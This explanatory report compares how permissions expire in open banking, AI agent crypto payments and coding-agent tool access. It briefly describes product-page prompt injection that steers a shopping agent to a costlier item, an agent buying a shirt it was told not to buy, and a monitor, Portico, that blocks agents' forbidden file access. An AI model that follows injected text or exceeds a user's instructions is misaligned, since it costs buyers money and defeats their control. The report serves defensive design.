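When a term ends, the customer may have to either re-authenticate, which checks whether the person at the screen is still Ana, or renew consent, which establishes whether Ana still wants the app to have her data. A stranger who gets into her budgeting app can easily confirm that "Ana" wants to continue, but a bank login would probably stop him. If Ana logs in at her bank only to clear a warning message, she has proved who she is without necessarily thinking about whether she still needs the app.

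### The EU: logging in again

The EU's time limit began as an exception to a stricter rule. The second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication every time customers view a payment account online, whether directly or through another company. This means logging in with at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. PayTechLaw's *Revised regulatory technical standards on strong customer authentication* explains that requiring this login for every access would have made services like Ana's app uneconomic.

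The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards, therefore let banks skip the login if the app could see only the balance and recent transactions, with no sensitive payment data. The customer still had to log in at the first access and at least every 90 days after that.

Under the 90-day rule, the app lost its access if Ana did not log in again, because the bank could no longer skip the identity check. The rule set no time limit on her consent.

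Banks were allowed to skip the login but did not have to. In October 2021, the EBA (2021) reported that some banks were applying this exception in ways that harmed the services that relied on it. The following April, the EBA (2022) announced a ban on banks requiring the extra logins when customers use an account information service, as long as certain conditions are met. The EBA also extended the interval from 90 to 180 days, as CMS's *Regulatory technical standards on strong customer authentication and secure communication under PSD2* (2022) notes.

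The 180-day login will probably remain the EU rule until new legislation replaces it. Negotiators agreed on a Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and a European Parliament committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook* puts the start date at 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so it cannot apply before 2028. The regulation will require dashboards where customers can see, withdraw and restore the access they have given, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

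### The UK: confirming consent

The UK had the same 90-day login until November 2021, when the FCA replaced it with a confirmation in the app. Ana now needs to log in at her bank only when she first connects the app. After that, the app must ask her at least every 90 days whether she still consents. If she doesn't answer, it must stop fetching her data until she does, as PwC's *FCA clarifies safeguarding and SCA requirements for payment and e-money firms* explains. One confirmation can cover several accounts if the app clearly identifies them.

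Some customers may still have to use the old login as well. According to Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS*, the FCA made the change optional for banks, though it strongly encouraged them to adopt it and left open the possibility of making it mandatory.

The change also affects who enforces the expiry. Under the EU rule, the bank can refuse to supply data until the customer logs in. In the UK, the company that wants the data asks the customer for the renewal, and it does not have to tell the bank what the customer answered. A dishonest company, or a thief who has stolen an honest company's credentials, might keep requesting data after the 90 days are up, and the bank would not necessarily know that the consent had lapsed.

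The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, had wanted the bank to keep a larger role. It thought the safest approach was for customers to give consent directly to the bank, which holds their data.

*UK data consent changes*, a guide from Yapily, a company that connects apps to banks, still gives the 90-day confirmation as the current rule and says a ticked checkbox is enough. The rule's future is less clear. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published in July 2026, the UK government restated a commitment to revoke the existing regulations on strong authentication so that the FCA can write its own, but did not mention the 90-day confirmation. The FCA planned to consult on long-term open banking rules before the end of 2026.

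The government's consultation also covers permissions to move money. It proposes giving payment companies the right to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments, and asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for payments made by AI agents.

### The US: one year at most

Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule implementing it in October 2024. A company may collect a consumer's data for at most one year after the consumer's latest authorization, and must get a new authorization by the anniversary to continue, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

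The rule limits the scope of the permission as well as its duration. The company may use the data only as needed to deliver the product the consumer asked for. It must get the consumer's signed, "express informed consent" and make revoking it as easy as giving it, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024). When someone revokes access, it must end immediately, and the company must delete the data by default, the CFPB (2024) explained.

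Nobody can currently rely on these protections. The rule has not been repealed, but a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing it, finding that the rule probably exceeded the agency's legal authority. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that an appeal is on hold while the CFPB revises the rule. The CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, and it was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit (2026), which sells credit data services.

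The proposal is not public, so it is unknown whether the one-year limit will remain. Lawyers expect the main change to concern fees, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center of Section* (2026) reports that the CFPB may let banks charge for access to the data.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time between renewals | 180 days, previously 90 | 90 days | One year |
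| What the customer does | Logs in at the bank again | Confirms consent with the app | Gives the company a new signed authorization |
| What this checks | Identity | Consent | Consent |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, with new legislation on the way | In force, with wider reform planned | Blocked by a court and under revision |

### How many customers dropped out

The most detailed figures come from companies that were losing customers. In mid-2020, members of the Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), a lobby group for financial technology companies, collected data on the 90-day login and gave it to the UK and EU authorities. *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication on the Open Banking*, written by FDATA Europe head Ghela Boskovich and published by The Paypers, summarises the results. Companies lost between 13% and 65% of their customers at renewal, depending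 on the type of business.

Boskovich gives a breakdown for one company. At the 90-day mark, 32.7% of its users failed to renew, though more than half of these later logged in to the service. Of the other 67%, only 40% renewed on time and the rest reconnected later. For every 1,000 users, this works out as follows:

| What the user did | Users per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Renewed on time | 269 |
| Reconnected later | 404 |
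| Did not renew, but later logged in to the service | At least 164 |
| Did not renew or log in | At most 163 |

The 90-day login rule interrupted the service for about 731 of the 1,000 users, and at least 568 of them came back in some form. The people expiry is meant to protect, those who behaved as if they had forgotten or abandoned the service, numbered at most 163. At this company, the rule interrupted at least three people who still seemed interested for every one who did not.

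This is weak evidence for open banking as a whole. FDATA was campaigning against the rule, and Boskovich's article does not name the companies, explain how they counted or give the number of users. The company in the breakdown may have been affected more than most. Some renewals failed because the bank's connection broke, not because the customer lost interest or gave up. Logging in to an app doesn't prove that someone wants it to keep collecting bank data, since they might be checking an old budget or closing their account.

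The figures also apply only to a repeated bank login. They don't show how many people would drop out if they only had to tick a box in the app, as in the UK now, or renew once a year. The US rule has not produced that data because the court blocked its enforcement.

The FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS* describes the 90-day login requirement as a source of friction that makes customers more likely to drop out. But the FCA wrote in its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) that it knew of no data that would let it predict how many more customers companies would keep if the requirement ended. It had apparently not found FDATA's figures good enough for an estimate. The change had broad support among those who replied to the FCA's consultation. Three of the 90 respondents opposed ending the 90-day login, and two thought the change did not go far enough.

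### Whether expiry prevented any harm

The benefits of the 90-day limit are even less well documented. Neither FDATA nor the Consumer Panel cited a theft or misuse of data that expiry had prevented, though FDATA had no reason to look for one. The Panel argued from principle that expiry protects people who have stopped using a service or are less confident online, because companies can't access customers' data unless the customers renew. The FCA's table of costs and benefits lists no cost to customers from ending the repeated login.

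The UK government's consultation offers the closest thing to evidence of a benefit, citing an earlier review which found that the technical standards behind strong authentication had reduced fraud. But those standards also cover logins for making payments, where a thief can take money directly, so the finding doesn't show how much fraud was prevented by making customers log in again so that an app can keep reading their data.

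The limit may have helped even though there is no evidence that it did. If an app loses access to a forgotten account and a thief later breaks into the app's servers, the customer will probably never learn that expiry protected them. Regulators could look for an effect by comparing breaches under different time limits. They would need to know how many of the exposed connections customers had stopped using, and how much recent bank data the thief got from each.

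A renewal also can't reveal that an honest company has been hacked, as Drift's owner was. Ana could pass the bank's identity check, confirm that she wants the app and renew a permission that an attacker is already using.

### Short terms and automatic renewals

The case for a short term is clearest when a customer forgets an app. If Ana stops wanting the app at a random point in the term and never renews, it keeps its access for half a term on average, just as a leaked key does when its owner replaces keys on a schedule. The average is 45 days with a 90-day limit, 90 days with a 180-day limit and about six months with a one-year limit.

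This calculation assumes that Ana stops to think before she renews. If she confirms out of habit, she gives the app another full term, and that habit seems more likely the more often she has to renew. A customer with one app connected to three banks had to log in about 12 times a year under the 90-day rule. The 180-day rule cuts this to about six, and the UK's combined confirmation to about four. The UK method interrupts people least often, but ticking a box also takes the least thought. The Consumer Panel had warned against consent given by ticking a box without realising what it means.

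The Panel agreed that logging in every 90 days was too much trouble for many people. It suggested a term of six months or a year, with the bank reminding customers every 90 days that an app was still reading their account and telling them how to stop it. A reminder doesn't interrupt a service that the customer wants, but it also doesn't end access for someone who ignores it. The EU's planned dashboards similarly help only customers who look at them. Keeping the expiry date as well would eventually end the permissions that nobody looks at.

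The Panel also wanted companies to stop reading the data of inactive customers. A rule based on inactivity could spare regular users most of the interruptions and still close forgotten connections. But inactive customers are hard to identify. Some open banking services work in the background, so a customer may depend on one for months without opening it. The bank also can't see how often someone uses another company's app, so it would have to rely on that company to report when its own access should end.

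## Payment mandates: which wallet signatures stay within what the buyer approved

Open banking rules limit how long a company can read an account. A buyer who lets an AI agent pay for things also needs to limit where the money goes. To do this, the buyer approves a mandate in advance that specifies who can receive money, in which currency or token, how much in total, and between which times. The agent can then pay without asking again, as long as it stays within these limits.

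It is hard to tell whether a crypto payment stays within the mandate the buyer approved, because the wallet signs a message to a smart contract, and that message can permit more than the mandate does. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of signature can stay within a mandate and presents a program that checks a message before the wallet signs it.

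### How agents pay with AP2 and x402

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google first published in 2025, is a set of rules for purchases by AI agents. Version 0.2, from April 2026, extended the rules to purchases made while the buyer is away. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to examine for *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built their own.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy a coffee subscription while she is at work. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

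1. The agent drafts an open mandate that lists Ana's limits.
2. Ana reads and approves it on a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model. The open mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final order.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for that order and its exact price. The shop and the payment companies check it against the open mandate and refuse the order if it breaks Ana's limits.

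If Ana is present, she approves the closed mandate herself and doesn't need an open one.

An open mandate is a standing permission, and AP2 recommends giving it the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. An example mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* lasts one hour and lets the agent pay up to 200 dollars to a single shop. For repeat purchases, the buyer can also set a total budget and limit how often the agent may pay.

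These limits protect the buyer only if the software fills them in. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents omits the list of limits, and that the checking code finds no violation when the list is empty. That agent is for purchases the buyer confirms in person, so the buyer can still reject a bad order, but only if they notice it.

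x402 is a protocol for paying over the web with crypto tokens, often in very small amounts. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-standing status code for "Payment Required". Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the steps. An agent requests a paid page, and the server replies with the price, the token and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server usually passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain.

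*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 million x402 transactions worth over $40 million, an average of roughly 27 cents each. A settled payment is effectively irreversible, and the buyer has no equivalent of a card chargeback, so the check before signing matters more than it would for a card.

### A coffee subscription with the right details

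In the main example from You et al., the buyer's mandate is to pay the shop Bean & Byte at most 25 USDC by Friday on Base, an Ethereum-compatible blockchain. USDC is a token worth one dollar. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, the kind of message that creates a token allowance.

| | Ana's mandate | What the permit displays | What the permit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Bean & Byte | Bean & Byte's address, as spender | Any address the spender chooses |
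| Amount | At most 25 USDC | 25 USDC | Up to 25 USDC in total |
| Blockchain | Base | Base | Base |
| Time | By Friday | A deadline on Friday | Any time after someone submits the permit |

Although everything on the screen matches the mandate, a permit's deadline does not apply to the allowance it creates. If a facilitator submits this permit on Thursday, whoever controls the shop's key can still spend the 25 USDC next month and send the money anywhere.

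If the shop collects its 25 USDC straight away, the allowance falls to zero and no harm follows. But the allowance can go unused if the shop cancels the order, or if the agent sees an error and pays by another method. A thief who later steals the shop's key could then take 25 USDC from Ana and from every other customer with an unused allowance. Ana could pay 25 USDC for her coffee and lose another 25 through the permit she signed for the same purchase.

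### Defining what a signature allows

You and colleagues write a mandate as

*M* = (*c*, *a*, *Y*, *κ*, [*t*₀, *t*₁]).

Here *c* is the blockchain, *a* is the token's contract, *Y* is the finite set of addresses that may receive money, *κ* is the cap on the total, and *t*₀ and *t*₁ are the start and end of the permitted period. In Ana's mandate, *Y* contains only Bean & Byte's address, and *κ* is 25 USDC, written as 25,000,000 because the contract counts USDC in millionths.

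A mandate permits some sequences of transfers out of the buyer's account and forbids others. The set of permitted sequences is ⟦*M*⟧. A sequence belongs to it if every transfer uses blockchain *c* and token *a*, and if the recipients *toᵢ*, times *τᵢ* and amounts *vᵢ* satisfy

*toᵢ* ∈ *Y* and *t*₀ ≤ *τᵢ* ≤ *t*₁ for every transfer *i*, and Σ*vᵢ* ≤ *κ*.

Ana's mandate permits one transfer of 25 USDC to the shop on Thursday. It also permits 10 USDC on Wednesday and 15 on Thursday, but it forbids 25 USDC on Saturday.

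The authority closure of a signed object *σ*, written Auth(*σ*), is the set of all transfer sequences that someone holding *σ* could cause without another signature from the buyer. It depends on the state of the account, such as which allowances are already open. The definition covers the worst case, in which everyone except the buyer, including the agent, the shop and the facilitator, is working for a thief who decides when to submit the object, how often to try and how to split the money.

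A signed object refines a mandate if

Auth(*σ*) ⊆ ⟦*M*⟧,

meaning that nobody can use the signature to do anything the buyer did not approve. The coffee permit's closure includes the harmless payment on Thursday, but also a transfer of 25 USDC to a thief next month. That one sequence is enough for the permit to fail, however unlikely it is.

### Payee, cap and time

You and colleagues prove that a signature that can move tokens refines a mandate only if it meets three conditions:

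1. It fixes who receives the money.
2. It caps the total.
3. It confines the transfers themselves to the mandate's time window.

The proof has three cases. If a signature leaves the recipient open, a thief can pick an address outside *Y*. If it has no cap, the thief can keep taking money until the total exceeds *κ*. If it has no time limit on transfers, the thief can wait until after *t*₁ to take money. In each case, the resulting sequence is outside ⟦*M*⟧. The values must also fit the mandate, since a signature can name the wrong payee or set the cap too high.

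Some kinds of signature can't meet the conditions, whatever values the agent fills in:

| Signature | Recipient | Total | Time of transfer | Can it refine a mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or permit | Spender chooses | Capped, unless unlimited | No end | No |
| Permit2 allowance | Spender chooses | Capped, unless unlimited | Ends at expiry | No |
| Plain Permit2 transfer | Spender chooses | Capped | Ends at deadline | No |
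| Permit2 transfer through x402's contract | Fixed | Capped | Start and end | Yes |
| ERC-3009 authorization | Fixed | Capped | Start and end | Yes |
| ERC-7710 delegation | Depends on its conditions | Depends on its conditions | Depends on its conditions | Yes, with the right conditions |

**ERC-3009** is the simplest signature that stays within what the buyer approved. The buyer signs the recipient, the amount, the earliest and latest times, and a serial number that the token's contract accepts only once. Anyone can submit the signed message, but nobody can change its terms. If Ana's agent had requested an ERC-3009 authorization, a thief could have used it only to pay Bean & Byte 25 USDC by Friday. According to x402's *Exact*, the protocol uses this method by default when a token supports it, as USDC does.

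**Permit2** is a shared contract for tokens that lack ERC-3009. The owner gives Permit2 one ordinary token allowance, and Permit2 then moves tokens whenever the owner signs a message for it. A message can create an allowance that expires or permit a single transfer. In both cases the spender normally chooses the recipient, so neither satisfies a mandate that names a payee.

x402 solves this by adding the shop's address to the signed message and naming a special contract as the spender. That contract pays only the address in the message. The protection comes from the contract's code, because a different contract could accept a message in the same format and ignore the address. A wallet therefore has to know which contract it is dealing with. A second x402 contract works the same way but lets a named facilitator collect any amount up to a signed maximum, which suits services that charge by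 use.

The initial allowance to Permit2 is often unlimited and never expires. You et al. treat it as harmless because Permit2 needs a further signature before it can move any tokens. That is true as long as Permit2's code has no flaw. Multichain's users had also given open allowances to a contract they had reason to trust, and that contract had a flaw. A comparable flaw in Permit2 would put every wallet with such an allowance at risk.

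**ERC-7710** lets the owner of a smart account, an account that runs a program, delegate some of the account's powers to someone else. In MetaMask's description of its use with x402, the buyer signs a delegation, and the facilitator uses it to collect the payment. A delegation is unrestricted until the buyer adds conditions. For a payment, it needs a spending cap, a time limit and a fixed recipient.

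A delegation that fixes the recipient must also allow only the function `transfer`. If it allows `approve` as well, the facilitator can give the shop an allowance instead of paying it, and the shop can then send the money anywhere.

Even an ordinary signed transfer can go beyond what the buyer approved. It fixes the recipient and the amount but has no expiry, so an agent that holds one can submit it long after the mandate's deadline. If the wallet submits the transfer itself, it usually goes through soon, but Ethereum transactions can wait in a queue past the deadline. You et al. recommend that wallets refuse ordinary transfers when the mandate has a deadline.

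### Session keys and spending limits

An agent that makes hundreds of small payments can't ask its owner to sign each one. The owner can instead give it a session key, a temporary key that the owner's account accepts only within set limits, such as a spending cap and an end date. This is safer than giving the agent the wallet's private key because, as Algithami (2026) points out in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, whoever holds that key controls the assets.

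If those limits are part of the agent's own software, a prompt injection may get around them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting spending caps, approved payees and time windows as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the agent's software misbehaves. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, treat spending limits as conditions that depend on the blockchain's state at the time of the transaction. In practice, the account has to track what the agent has already spent.

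Limits that renew are easy to misread. A limit of 25 USDC a day resembles Ana's mandate but lets the agent spend 175 USDC over seven days, or 200 USDC if the seven days begin partway through a daily period and so touch eight periods. Such a limit is fine for a daily expense but far too high for one coffee subscription.

Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent sends a signed payment of 25 USDC, gets no reply and asks the wallet to sign another. Both signatures are valid, so the shop can collect 50 USDC, even though each payment is within the cap. Sending the same ERC-3009 authorization again would be safe, because the contract accepts its serial number only once. If the wallet signs a new one, it has to count the unused first authorization towards the cap until it expires.

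### Why the usual checks fail

The coffee permit passes the most obvious check, which compares the payee, amount, token, blockchain and expiry on the screen with the mandate. It passes because the check wrongly treats the spender as the payee and the deadline as the end of the permission.

Wallets that simulate transactions don't catch the coffee permit either, because submitting it changes no balance. A better simulation might include the shop collecting its payment, but that is only one of the sequences the permit allows, and the simulation would still miss a thief spending the allowance next month.

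An x402 facilitator also checks signed payments, but it compares them with the requirements that the shop's server supplied. If an attacker has changed the server's payment address, the signed payment will match the attacker's address and pass. The facilitator never receives Ana's mandate. You et al. suggest that the agent's software send a cryptographic commitment to the mandate along with the payment, so that the facilitator could check the payment against what the buyer approved.

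### Testing the checks against 2,130 signatures

You et al. built a checker called Closure. For each object a wallet is about to sign, Closure works out who could receive money, how much and when, and compares this with the mandate. It has rules for some contracts and assumes the worst case for all others.

To test it, they generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 kinds, some correct and some with mistakes such as a wrong payee or a late deadline. They ran 62,979 short attack programs against these objects on a local blockchain. A program could wait, submit an object, choose a recipient or spend an allowance the object had created. An object counted as violating its mandate if any program moved money in a way the mandate forbade. By this measure, 1,680 objects violated their mandates and 450 did not.

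| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Simulate the expected payment | 840 |
| Address policy | 646 |
| Simulate, then look for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Compare payee, amount, token and blockchain | 570 |
| Compare the same fields and the expiry | 295 |
| Allow only suitable kinds of signature, then compare fields and expiry | 175 |
| Closure | 0 |

The address policy accepts an object if every address belongs to an approved payee or a known contract, the amount, token and blockchain match, and no allowance is unlimited. It rejected 108 of the 450 acceptable objects, while Closure accepted them all.

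The x402 facilitator's check applied to 780 of the violating objects. It accepted 120 of these when the shop's requirements matched the mandate, and 690 when a dishonest shop had written its requirements to match the faulty payment.

Combining several checks helps less than one might expect. Of the violating objects, 265 passed both the address policy and the comparison of fields and expiry. These varied widely in how dangerous they were. Ninety were permits and Permit2 messages with the same basic fault as the coffee permit, and 30 were pairs of signatures for one payment, as a retry produces. Another 90 became valid before the mandate began. The remaining 55 exceeded the cap by only a few of the token's smallest units, which would hardly matter to a buyer.

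One of the 90 was a permit for 285.09 USDC. It named the approved payee as spender, matched the cap exactly and had a deadline 30.8 hours after signing, before the mandate expired at 46.4 hours. The field check, the address policy and the simulation all accepted it. An attack program submitted the permit at once, then sent the 285.09 USDC to its own address 31.9 days after signing, 30 days after the mandate had expired. Closure rejected the permit, listing the recipient and the time as the reasons.

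How much a mistake costs the buyer can depend on the kind of signature. USDC has six decimal places, while many other tokens have 18. An agent that uses 18 for USDC would ask for 25 trillion USDC instead of 25. An ERC-3009 transfer for that amount fails because the buyer doesn't have that much, but an allowance that large lets the spender take the buyer's whole balance.

Closure's perfect score is less surprising because You and colleagues wrote both the checker and the attacks, so they could have missed the same problem in both. To reduce that risk, they used a standard testing tool to generate its own sequences for a sample of 71 objects. It found violations in 49 of the 56 violating objects and in none of the acceptable ones. Most of the seven it missed required an exact time or amount.

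They also added Closure to x402's standard client software and made test purchases of 25 USDC, which went through. Before the wallet signed anything, Closure refused a request to pay 25 USDC to a different payee and another to pay 26 USDC to the approved shop. It typically decided in 12 microseconds or less, too little delay to justify leaving such a check out of a wallet.

### What the result depends on

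The proof assumes that the contracts in Closure's registry do what their published code specifies. You et al. argue that an out-of-date registry can make Closure reject good payments but not accept bad ones. This is true for new contracts that are not yet in the registry. But if a contract's operator can change its code after registration, an old entry could make Closure accept a dangerous signature.

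Closure also depends on translating the mandate correctly. AP2 identifies a shop by details such as its name and website and gives prices in cents, while a token's contract takes an address and a number of base units. If the wallet looks up the wrong address for Bean & Byte, Closure will approve payments to that address. Units are also easy to get wrong. AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50.

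The test objects were all generated, so the 265 does not measure how often agents ask wallets to sign such things. That would require a sample of real requests. Closure never rejected an acceptable payment in the same collection, but real buyers will probably use contracts it doesn't recognize.

The strict definition may also seem excessive, because it treats even the payee as a possible thief. Once Bean & Byte has received 25 USDC, it can send the money anywhere, so Ana may not care if the shop has her payment sent directly to its supplier. You et al. therefore tested a relaxed definition, under which a transfer counts as paying the shop if the shop chose the recipient. This made 60 of the violating objects acceptable. Permit2 messages that name the payee as spender can now pass, but the coffee permit still fails because its allowance never expires.

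The relaxed definition is reasonable for a signature that lasts ten minutes and names a shop the buyer trusts. A longer time limit is riskier because it gives an attacker more time to steal the shop's key, even if the shop is honest. The OAuth tokens stolen in the Drift and Vercel breaches were also held by honest companies. An ERC-3009 authorization gives stronger protection for not much more effort, so there is little reason to accept the weaker kind of signature when the payment token supports both.

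### Proving what the buyer authorised

A signature can stay within the mandate and still authorize a purchase the buyer did not want. Louck and colleagues found that text in a product description can lead an agent to choose a more expensive item, and that the resulting order passes all of AP2's checks. A tight price limit reduces the possible loss, but the mandate can't record why the agent chose one product over another.

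The buyer may then have trouble proving what they asked for. In an August Fortune article, *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

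A standing permission can let an agent buy something the user told it not to buy. The user may have given the agent's application access to the shop weeks earlier, through an OAuth grant that covers buying. The shop receives a valid token but not the user's instruction, which stays with the agent's provider, so it completes the sale.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each user request into limits the user approves, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and sign a record of them. The agent would then include a reference number for the task in every request it makes, and the shop would check the limits before completing a sale. The provider would also keep the user's original words so an investigator could tell whether the limits reflected them.

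AP2's mandates can already show what the buyer approved. You et al. propose also tying each closed payment mandate to the exact object the wallet signs, which would prove which signature belonged to which purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved to look up what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

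Good records do not settle who has to pay for the shirt. AP2's specification does not cover how disputes are resolved, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how a buyer can get it. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep records of what they do for users. But Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved, which the buyer of the shirt would need.

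## Coding agents: permissions that end with the subtask

If the shop had cancelled Ana's coffee order on Tuesday, her mandate would still have allowed the payment until Friday. She had to choose the end date before she could know how long the permission would be needed. Some designs for coding agents, which edit, test and publish software, try to end each permission when it is no longer needed. This suits coding because a computer can often tell when a step is finished, for example when the code passes its tests.

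### Expiry by clock and expiry by event

A service can enforce an expiry time just by checking its own clock, but choosing that time is difficult. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that a token can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. An agent given an hour of access has 56 minutes more than it needs if the job takes four minutes, and loses access before it finishes if the job takes 70.

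Expiry by event avoids this guess by ending the permission when something happens, such as a job finishing. But a program has to detect the event, and the service has to receive notice of it. If either step fails, the permission stays open.

A permission can end when its task finishes and also have a time limit. GitHub, where developers store and build code, creates a token for each automated job. The token expires when the job finishes or after a set time, which is six hours on GitHub's own machines. Because of the time limit, the token would still expire if GitHub failed to register the end of the job.

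### Leases

A right that lapses unless its holder renews it is usually called a lease, a term that comes from research on file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as an agreement that gives someone certain rights over a piece of property only until a set time.

They were studying workstations that kept temporary copies of files from a central server. In their example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease, during which the server will not change the program without the workstation's approval. The workstation can use its copy without checking with the server until the lease expires, and then it has to check again. If someone installs a new version during the lease, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one has crashed and can't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change.

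A time limit keeps a crashed workstation from blocking the new version indefinitely, because the right ends even if the server receives no message from the holder. An expiry date on an API key is useful for the same reason, since the owner doesn't need to find or contact whoever has copied the key.

Short leases need more renewals, but these can add little traffic. Using measurements of file use, Gray and Cheriton calculated that keeping copies up to date with ten-second leases took only a tenth as many messages as checking at every use. Unlimited leases would have cut the server's total traffic by only about another 4%. Renewal was a much greater burden in open banking because customers had to do it themselves, whereas an agent's software can renew a permission without interrupting anyone.

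Automatic renewal can also keep an unneeded permission open. Gray and Cheriton point out that a workstation that renews its leases early will keep renewing them for files it no longer uses. An agent that renews its access on a timer could likewise keep that access after finishing its task.

### A second file for one step

Coding agents often have access to a whole project for a whole task, although they need some files for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a monitoring program that sits between the language model and its tools and checks every request.

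In the main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. Before the agent starts, someone writes a task contract that lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what else it may request, which events end that extra access, and what is always forbidden. The agent starts with the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test. It may request the serialization file, but it may never read the project's packaging notes or contact other computers.

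1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes. Portico refuses.
2. The agent requests the serialization file. The request matches a rule in the contract, so Portico grants it. This doesn't open the file yet. It creates temporary handles, which are references the agent must present to read or change the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file with these handles.
4. Portico runs the tests and they pass. This closes the grant, and the handles disappear from the agent's list of options.
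5. The agent presents an old handle again. Portico rejects it before anything happens to the file.

Closing the grant protects the file from later changes, but the agent retains the file's name and whatever it read there.

The language model can't open or close a grant by writing that a subtask has started or finished. Portico records such statements but acts only on events from sources it trusts, such as a test it ran itself, a new phase of the workflow or a decision by an authenticated person. After a grant closes, the agent needs another such event to regain access to the file.

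The agent can still influence how long it keeps access to the file, because the tests may never pass. The contract in the example also ends the grant when the work phase ends, but an agent stuck on a failing test could keep access for hours. Adding a maximum age, as GitHub does, would limit this.

### The three requirements

Santos-Grueiro formally states the requirements for such a system. *Vₜ* is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*. *J*(*α*, *sₜ*) means that the task justifies permission *α* in *sₜ*, the state of the work at that turn.

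1. **Expose only justified access.** *Vₜ* ⊆ {*α* : *J*(*α*, *sₜ*)}. The packaging notes, for example, never belong in *Vₜ*.
2. **Widen access only through an explicit grant.** If *α* was not part of the initial access and *α* ∈ *Vₜ₊₁* \ *Vₜ*, meaning that it is new at turn *t* + 1, then a grant rule matched the request in state *sₜ*, and *J*(*α*, *sₜ₊₁*) holds.
3. **Remove access when the grant closes.** If *c* is the first turn after Portico processes the closing event, then *α* ∉ *Vₜ* for every *t* ≥ *c*.

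The third requirement allows the agent to be granted access to the serialization file again. Each grant creates a new permission, so a second grant would add a different permission, *α′*, and the old handle would still fail.

*J* stands for what the task really justifies, which no program can compute. Portico enforces a substitute derived from the contract, so its protection is only as good as the contract. In one test, Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed the packaging notes as access the agent could request, and Portico granted it.

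### Comparison with a system that does not revoke

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave agents the same access at the same turns but never took it away. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| Measure | Portico | Same system without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later attempts to reread a file permitted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
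| Later forbidden writes carried out by a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Later forbidden actions carried out by a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The live-model tests covered changes to files, changes to a project's version history and connections to other computers.

These results are close to what the design guarantees, since a system that cancels handles should reject cancelled handles. They show that the mechanism works and had no downside in the ten reread runs, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission, because the model was explicitly told to try in the live-model tests. The samples are also small. The ten runs probably cover only two tasks, because the study usually ran each task five times.

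Portico also hides options that the agent can't currently use, but this seems to matter less than rejecting old handles. Santos-Grueiro tested a version that showed more options but enforced the same rules. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in 20 runs. Agents shown more options proposed more forbidden actions in those runs (84 versus 67), but fewer in another set of tasks (39 versus 48).

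### What Portico costs and assumes

In a larger set of repair tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. They stayed within the contract in every Portico run, but in only about 92% of runs with the fixed list. When agents used a version of Portico that didn't let them request more than their initial access, they completed only about 21% of the runs.

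Santos-Grueiro also tried Portico on real open-source Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In the main test, agents completed all 14 tasks under every setup without breaking the contract, even when they had full access. This shows that Portico can work on real code, but not that it prevented harm there. In further tests on such projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with Portico and in all 42 without revocation. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents never requested access again.

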